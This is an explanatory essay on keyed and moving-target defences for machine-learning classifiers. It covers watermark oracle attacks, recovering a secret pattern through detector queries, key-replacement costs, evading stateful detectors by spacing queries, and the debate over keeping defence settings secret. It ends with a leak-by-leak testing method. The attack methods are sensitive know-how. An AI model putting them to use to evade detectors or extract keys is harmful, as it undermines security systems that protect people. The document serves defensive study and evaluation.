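A digital watermark is a faint pattern that an owner adds to a picture or recording to prove where it came from. The detector holds the secret pattern and reports whether a file contains it. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, point out that the detector is a two-label classifier, and that attackers had long been using its answers against it. In an oracle attack, the attacker repeatedly alters a marked file and checks it with the detector, looking for the smallest change that stops the mark from being found. This is the same problem as evading a malware detector. In watermark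 estimation, the attacker uses the answers to reconstruct the pattern, much like using a classifier's answers to build a copy of it.

A simple case shows why a long key is no protection here. Suppose the pattern assigns a secret value wᵢ of +1 or −1 to each of 4,096 pixels, and the detector reports a mark when

Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ τ

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and τ is a threshold. There are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible patterns. The attacker first alters a marked picture until the detector only just finds the mark, then brightens one pixel. If the mark disappears, that pixel's value is −1; if it remains, the value is +1. Repeating this for each pixel reveals the entire pattern in 4,096 queries, plus a few to get close to the threshold. A yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, so a longer key does require more queries, but the number grows in proportion to the length of the key instead of doubling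 with every bit.

Real watermarks are more complicated, and Quiring and colleagues say that estimating one takes many queries. An attacker who only wants to remove the mark doesn't need to estimate it. Watermark designers had responded with stateful detectors, which look for suspicious series of queries. Quiring and colleagues adapted that defence to protect decision trees from copying, two years before Chen and colleagues proposed their detector for query attacks.

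Some recent watermarks still have weak keys. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) points out that one scheme, T2SMark, has a 16-bit master key, so an attacker can try all 65,536 values. With another, PRCMark, an attacker who recovers only part of the key can read the hidden message about as accurately as the owner can.

### Keyed defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent designers tend to claim less for their keys. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds a few secret learned inputs to a vision transformer. This made the model more robust to attacks built without knowing those inputs, but the paper does not establish how well an attacker could infer them. *SpanKey* (2026) uses a secret matrix to control who can use a network. It offers no cryptographic guarantee and assumes a limit on queries, because unlimited queries could help an attacker estimate the secret.

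*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) protects a model's weights from tampering by secretly reordering the channels in each layer. A layer with 64 channels has 64! possible orderings, which gives the 296-bit key calculated above. The paper explicitly does not claim cryptographic secrecy. It accepts that an attacker might use statistics to sort channels into rough groups, though not to order them within a group. If the attacker could identify eight groups of eight, the remaining uncertainty would fall to about 122 bits. The attacker still could not guess the full ordering, but may not need to if damaging the right group is enough.

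*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses one secret bit for each pixel value. The detector scales each value to a whole number and rounds it to the next prime down if the bit is 0, or the next prime up if it is 1. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares an image's nearest neighbours in this rounded form with its nearest neighbours in a neural network's internal representation, and treats a mismatch as a sign of attack. Kaul and colleagues prove bounds on the mismatch and report strong results, including against adaptive attackers.

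A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the key has 3,072 bits. But at the finer resolution given as an example, neighbouring primes are at most 0.0036 apart, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. An attacker who got every bit wrong would still calculate almost the same rounded image. AprilPyone and Kiya give this kind of similarity as one reason adaptive attacks defeated earlier defences that altered the input. Whether the similarity would help an attacker against this detector depends on how much the detector's comparison relies on those tiny differences.

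### What it costs to replace a key

The operator of a keyed classifier can't switch to a new key without retraining, because the network has learned to read images transformed with the old one. LINAC's accuracy, for example, fell from 93% to about 30% with random keys. AprilPyone and Kiya say the defender can replace the key by retraining the model, which in their experiments took 200 passes through the training data for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet, starting from an already trained network. Rusu and colleagues used 1,000 passes for LINAC, and the transformation roughly doubled the computation needed to train the network and answer queries. Taran and colleagues recommend a separate key for every device, such as each self-driving car, and accept that this complicates training.

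This puts a key under the same constraint as a Morphence pool. If training takes an hour and ten queries arrive each second, as in the earlier figures, an operator who prepares one model at a time has to keep each key for 36,000 queries. The slowest of the CIFAR-10 attacks on Blacklight averaged about 3,300 queries. If an attack on a keyed classifier took that many and the attacker sent all the traffic, a key change would interrupt fewer than one in ten attacks started at random times.

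An attacker who steals each new network can also keep up with the defender while doing less training. Rusu and colleagues trained the bypass for LINAC in 100 passes and the one for block shuffling in 300, adjusting only a single layer, whereas each defended network took 1,000 passes.

Using several keys makes it easier to replace one that leaks. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) tested four models with separate keys, chosen at random, and found that accuracy under attack stayed high when the attacker knew one of the keys. An operator who discovers a leak could retrain the affected model with a new key while the other three continue to answer.

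Watermark owners can spread the risk across several keys without retraining anything. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) suggests choosing a key from a set for each block of an image and having the detector try them all. Each key then needs a stricter detection threshold. With ten keys, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% means allowing only 0.1% per key, which makes faint marks harder to find.

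## Should defenders still keep their settings private?

Rashid and Such advise that a moving target defence should not expose sensitive information about how it operates, and that the defender should assume its settings may leak anyway. These recommendations don't conflict, because deciding what a defence relies on is separate from deciding what to publish about it afterwards. Security researchers largely agree that a design shouldn't rely on secrecy, but it is more debatable whether hiding the settings of a sound design still gains anything.

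### Why a leak is the safer assumption

An attacker can learn a setting without probing if somebody reveals it. Suppose 20 employees know Q, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of giving it away, accidentally or deliberately. The probability of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, in the first year and 70% within three years. The operator can't shrink the group very far, because the engineers who maintain the defence and the staff who read its logs can all see when the models change.

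Attackers can also guess the settings, because papers on these defences report the values used in their experiments, and an operator who copies a design may copy those values too. An attacker who suspects that a system uses Morphence can start by assuming that Q is 1,000, and one who suspects Blacklight can try a threshold of 0.5.

Secrecy can also mislead the operator. A fixed schedule can stop nine in ten long attacks that start at random times, and an operator who tests only such attacks won't learn that well-timed ones would always succeed. Hall and colleagues call this a false sense of security. They add that, in decades of experience, secrecy has also tended to weaken systems indirectly.

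Keeping settings private can hide mistakes in them. Rashid and Such had to probe MTDeep to discover that it rarely switched models, which anyone who could read its selection probabilities would have seen immediately.

### What secrecy can still gain

Hall and colleagues object to making secrecy a system's main protection, but they concede that hiding how the system works can help protect it. If a designer uses the best protections available and keeps them private, attackers first have to work out what those protections are.

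The 10,000 queries that revealed Morphence's Q would cost $10 to $15 at the prices online services typically charge, which is too little to deter attackers. The risk of detection might deter them, because that is roughly 70 to 100 times as many queries as a typical successful attack in the malware study needed. Publishing Q would let attackers skip those queries and the risk that comes with them. But secrecy has this benefit only against attackers who try to measure Q, and short attacks don't require knowing Q.

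Many attackers won't bother, and against them a secret fixed schedule can work better than a random one. Let x be the share of attackers who know when the last replacement happened. If Q is 1,000 and each attacker tries a 900-query attack once, the fixed schedule lets through

0.1(1 − x) + x = 0.1 + 0.9x

of the attacks. The memoryless schedule lets through 41% whatever x is. The fixed schedule is therefore better as long as x is below about 0.34.

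An operator who could be sure that two thirds of attackers would stay ignorant should choose the fixed schedule and hide it. But the operator can't measure x in advance, and x may not stay low, because one attacker can write a tool that watches for replacements and give it to all the others. Much of the disagreement about obscurity is over whether attackers stay ignorant. Anyone who expects them to learn should accept the 41%. Hiding Q then adds little, since knowing Q doesn't help an attacker predict a memoryless replacement.

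Experiments with randomised answers show a similar gap between naive and informed attackers. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, trained 50 simple classifiers, each on half the features, and used their votes to set the probability of returning each label. The attacker sent probes and built attacks from the ones the ensemble accepted. The researchers tested this on five datasets, including phishing pages and the mouse movements of people and bots.

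Randomising the answers reduced the attack's success by 22.9% on average when the attacker believed every answer. When the attacker instead submitted each probe five times and trusted only those that got through every time, the attack regained most of its lost success, coming within about 5% of what it achieved against the same classifiers without randomness. Exploration then took five times as many queries.

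### Published thresholds and gaming

When a threshold is published, people can also see exactly how much they have to change to get the decision they want. Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can change what the decision-maker sees.

Suppose an app store accepts programs with a trust score of at least 60, and any developer can easily add up to 10 points without making the program safer. If the store publishes the threshold, every program that starts at 50 or more gets in. The store could publish a threshold of 70 instead. Only programs that deserve at least 60 could then reach it, but honest developers whose programs score between 60 and 70 would have to do pointless work to qualify.

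Keeping the threshold secret prevents some of this gaming, but it also leaves an honest developer with no idea why the store refused a program or how to fix it. Secrecy does little against anyone who can keep trying. Attackers on stateful defences, for example, use refusals to learn how far apart their queries must be to avoid detection. Secrecy therefore suits a decision that each person faces once a year much better than a service that answers thousands of queries a day.

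### Pavlovic's defence of obscurity

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) directly disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. He objects that cryptographers let the attacker query the system freely but don't let the system query the attacker, which makes security look like a contest that favours the attacker from the start.

Pavlovic restates Kerckhoffs's principle in terms of game theory. Players in a game of imperfect information know each other's aims and habits but not each other's cards, while players in a game of incomplete information don't know the aims and habits either. A cipher that follows the principle is a game of imperfect information, because the enemy knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. Pavlovic suggests that real security contests are games of incomplete information. If so, defenders can improve their odds both by studying how attackers behave and by obscuring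 their own behaviour.

To illustrate this, he imagines two players with equal forces and borders of equal length. The defender has to hold enough territory to store something valuable. If the defender only pushes back wherever the attacker pushes, the attacker can see the weakest point and keeps gaining ground. If the defender instead gives up a little land to lure the attacker in, it can watch the attacker's next moves, and it wins in the long run if it started with enough land. Security teams do something similar with honeypots, decoy systems that they leave open and monitor.

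Pavlovic calls this a very crude picture, and his attacker takes every bait. It also supports watching attackers more than hiding numbers from them, because an operator who hides Q benefits in this game only if attackers respond by probing and somebody examines the probes.

His explanation of why people can hide keys but not programs counts against secret settings. A computer stores both as strings of bits, but encrypted data only have to be unreadable, whereas a disguised program has to be unreadable and still run. Theorists have proved that some programs can't meet both requirements. A similarity threshold is hard to hide for much the same reason, because the defence has to keep using it to refuse queries while the attacker watches.

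Even a key is hard to hide if it has to ship with the product. DVD makers encrypted their discs but had to put the key on every disc so that players could play them. The protection therefore depended on people not knowing where to look. A malware detector that runs on a customer's device has the same problem, because its settings have to be on the device too.

Pavlovic hopes for a different kind of obscurity, in which an attack is easy to run but very hard to invent, even for someone who has the system's code. To measure that difficulty, he considers the shortest programs that turn a description of the system S into a working attack A. The logical distance D(S, A) is the running time of the fastest of these programs. A system is logically secure if D(S, A) is large for every attack.

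This would be compatible with a public design, but he leaves most of the theory to future work. A hidden budget adds almost nothing to D(S, A), because an attacker who has invented an attack for Q = 1,000 only has to change one number to get the attack for Q = 2,000.

### Hiding something that the answers don't depend on

A threshold leaks because every refusal depends on it. Sethi and colleagues propose hiding which features of an input are most informative, so that the defender can still recognise attacks that evade the classifier.

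A weakness of very strict classifiers is that attackers must learn what legitimate inputs look like to get past them. On one artificial dataset with ten features, a classifier that accepted only inputs close to known legitimate ones let through 4% of attack samples, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier. But in a separate check, 67% of the attack samples aimed at the strict classifier looked like legitimate data, compared with 10% of those aimed at the ordinary one. The defender then has trouble telling attacks from legitimate inputs and can't easily collect clean data for retraining.

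A designer can limit what an attacker learns by leaving some informative features out of the classifier that answers queries. An attacker who probes that classifier learns to imitate only the features that affect its answers, so the defender can check the omitted features for signs that something is wrong.

Unlike thresholds and budgets, this secret isn't revealed by ordinary use. However, using fewer features makes the classifier easier to evade in the first place. The secret also starts to leak if the operator visibly acts on it, for example by banning accounts, because the attacker can then see outcomes that depend on the hidden features. And it offers little protection against a gray-box attacker who has the training data and can work out which features matter.

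### Who looks for flaws in open and closed systems?

Secrecy discourages honest researchers as well as attackers. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model this effect as a game between good researchers, who report flaws so the owner can fix them, and bad ones, who exploit or sell them. Each researcher chooses one system to examine, at a cost k if it is closed and at no cost if it is open. A system can be closed because its owner hides how it works or threatens to sue people who study it.

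If n researchers choose the same system, researcher i is the first to find a flaw with probability

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ))

where sᵢ is the researcher's skill and w is a weight that rises with skill. Equally skilled researchers each have a chance of 1/n. Good and bad researchers have the same range of skills, so the only systematic difference between them is the reward. In the simplest version, being first is worth V_B to a bad researcher and a smaller amount, V_G, to a good one, because extortion pays better than reporting.

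Suppose there are two equally skilled researchers, and each has a 20% chance of being bad. Let V_B be 4, V_G be 2 and k be 1. If bad researchers choose the closed system and good ones choose the open system, neither kind can do better by switching:

| System | Chance of being first | Net value to a bad researcher | Net value to a good researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Closed | 0.9 | 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 |

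Fewer researchers search the closed system, which makes it worth the effort for a bad researcher but not for a good one. If at least one of the two researchers is bad, which happens 36% of the time, a bad researcher finds the closed system's flaw first. In this example, a bad researcher never finds the open system's flaw first.

Obscurity does work if the cost of overcoming it is high enough. When k is 3, both kinds of researcher prefer the open system. A bad one gets there first 20% of the time, and nobody examines the closed system. Park and Park exclude this case from the two-researcher game by requiring V_B to be at least 2k. They consider very high costs unrealistic because researchers have long found flaws in closed products.

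They then consider many researchers and many systems. Rewards vary from person to person but tend to be higher for bad researchers. In every equilibrium where anyone examines a closed system, bad researchers win a larger share of the value in closed systems than in open ones. If there are enough researchers, and very large rewards are sufficiently more common among the bad ones, each closed system is also more likely overall to have its flaw found first by a bad researcher.

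The number of researchers needed can be small. Park and Park calculated how many would guarantee the result in 54 combinations of cost, skill and reward, assuming one open system, one closed system and one bad researcher in every five. In 48 of the combinations, an average of fewer than 100 was enough. The highest figure was 4,303, when good and bad researchers had nearly the same rewards. ChatGPT produced the figures, and Park and Park checked each one with a separate program.

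The proof assumes that at least some good researchers can examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a little and the crowd is very large, only the most highly motivated people will examine anything, and the mix of good and bad among them may become the same everywhere. Park and Park expect their result to still hold for realistic numbers of researchers, but they haven't proved it.

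They also leave out what happens after a discovery. They count a flaw reported by a good researcher in the system's favour even if the owner never fixes it. This matters more now that, as they acknowledge, AI tools find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. They suggest that the backlog could discourage good researchers and so strengthen their result. But it also makes a good researcher's discovery less valuable, because an attacker may find the same flaw before it is fixed.

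### Does the argument apply to a number such as Q?

The game describes flaws that an owner can fix. If an honest researcher is the first to find and report a mistake in how a defence selects its models, every operator can correct it, and an attacker who looks later finds nothing.

It matters much less for Q. A researcher who reports that Q is 1,000 tells the operator nothing new. The operator has nothing to repair, and if they change the number, the next attacker can measure the new one. Ten attackers can each discover Q without hindering one another, so the formula for who finds it first doesn't apply.

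Good and bad researchers also face different costs, although Park and Park assign both the same cost, k. The queries for Q cost $10 to $15, trivial compared with what successful malware can earn. Terms of service that forbid probing can be a much larger obstacle, but only for people who obey them. An operator who hides Q and bans research may therefore discourage honest researchers while barely affecting attackers.

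This supports publishing the design and the method for choosing its settings, but gives less reason to publish the current value of Q. There is still some reason to publish it, because the value itself can be a mistake. StratDef, for example, gives one of two models a probability of 0.985507, and an outsider who saw that setting might well ask whether the defence was switching between models at all. The operator can get most of that scrutiny by publishing the range of values the method can produce.

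### What to show, and to whom

Hall and colleagues stress that transparency doesn't require disclosing every detail. The computer security practices they describe give different people different information at different times. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay, to allow time for a fix. Entrants in NIST's competitions to choose cryptographic standards must publish full descriptions of their algorithms. Companies then use the tested algorithms inside products whose wider design stays secret.

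The paper is mainly about what AI developers could learn from this history. According to the paper, AI companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data, train models and fine-tune them. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to study the tools' weaknesses, and some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers met similar hostility in earlier decades, before companies began to invite reports and pay for them. Park and Park, one of whom also worked on that earlier paper, say that AI companies now use arguments for obscurity to justify keeping models secret.

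Hall and colleagues recommend a clear process for reporting flaws in AI systems and protection for the people who report them. They also want developers to describe what a system does not protect against as carefully as what it does. For a moving target defence, the developer might state that the switching schedule isn't expected to stop attacks that need fewer than 150 queries. Customers would then know not to depend on the schedule alone, and attackers would learn little that they couldn't find out from a few attempts.

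Their evidence is a history of security norms, not a measurement of how disclosure affects attacks on AI. They also report little agreement about which kinds of access to an AI model are necessary or sufficient. They cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the problems found.

Applied to the defences discussed here, the arguments suggest roughly this division:

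| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The design and the method for choosing settings | Everyone | Outsiders can find mistakes that the operator can fix |
| Test results with every setting known to the attacker | Everyone | Customers can see how much protection remains after a leak |
| Current values of the settings | Outside evaluators, under agreement | Evaluators need them for testing, and publication would save attackers some probing |
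| Live keys and future draws | Nobody outside the running system | The defence depends on them, and evaluators can use test keys |

Showing the settings to evaluators makes a leak more likely. If ten evaluators join the 20 employees in the earlier example, the chance of a leak within a year rises from 33% to 45%. An operator who designed the defence on the assumption that its settings will leak can accept this added risk.

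### Testing the defence one leak at a time

If operators assume that settings will leak, they should measure what each leak would do. A tester can attack the same defence repeatedly, giving the attacker one more piece of information each time:

| Step | What the attacker knows | What a large rise in evasion would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The design, but no settings | This is the starting point |
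| 1 | Also Q, and when the last replacement happened | The defence relied on a secret schedule |
| 2 | Also the models in the pool and their probabilities | The defence relied on a secret pool or badly chosen probabilities |
| 3 | Also the current key, if there is one | The key was doing useful work, so the operator must be able to replace it |

The effect of the leak at step j is E_j − E_(j−1), where E_j is the evasion rate at that step. For a stateful defence, the tester would add a step that reveals the similarity threshold.

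For the email provider with two detectors, the test would show a rise of 12 percentage points if the provider used detector A 70% of the time, and no rise if it used each detector half the time. The provider would learn from the rise that it should change its probabilities rather than guard them more closely.

Step 1 has to include the time of the last replacement, because an attacker who knows only Q still has to start at a random time. A tester who revealed only Q might wrongly conclude that the schedule was safe to publish.

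The attacker must be free to look for the settings at step 0. A test of Blacklight that left out Feng and colleagues' search for a safe spacing would have made the secret threshold seem to give almost perfect protection. The tester should also count the probing queries and accounts used at every step, because a leak may let the attacker succeed with far fewer queries or accounts even if the evasion rate stays the same.

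The attacker also has to redesign the attack whenever they learn something new. Otherwise, as in the white-box tests of HybridMTD, the test doesn't measure how much full knowledge helps. The best attack's evasion rate shouldn't fall as the attacker learns more, because the attacker can always ignore the extra information. If it does fall, the tester needs a better attack or more samples. The gray-box query attack's lower average on AndroZoo is a warning sign of this problem.

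Detecting a small rise in the evasion rate takes a large sample. Rashid and Such attacked with 229 malware samples from DREBIN. If about 70% of the samples evade detection, and each step uses a separate set of 229, the difference in evasion rate between two steps has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Narrowing this to 3 points would take about 1,800 samples per step. Using the same samples at every step usually helps, because differences between the samples largely cancel out.

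The order of the leaks can also matter, because knowing the schedule may help only an attacker who already knows the pool. If the schedule, the pool and the key are three separate secrets, there are 2³ = 8 combinations of known and unknown. A tester who can't try all eight should at least test the defence with each secret leaked alone and then with all three leaked together.

The tester has to report the evasion rates themselves as well as the rises. Rusu and colleagues reduced the block-shuffling defence's robust accuracy to zero without having the key. Revealing the key could not have made that result worse, so a tester who looked only at the last rise might have concluded that the defence could survive a leaked key.

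A rise in the evasion rate at step 3 is acceptable if a new key reverses it. The tester should replace the key and attack again, first with the old adversarial examples and then with a fresh attack that doesn't use the new key. If the evasion rate stays high, replacing the key after a real leak wouldn't restore the protection.
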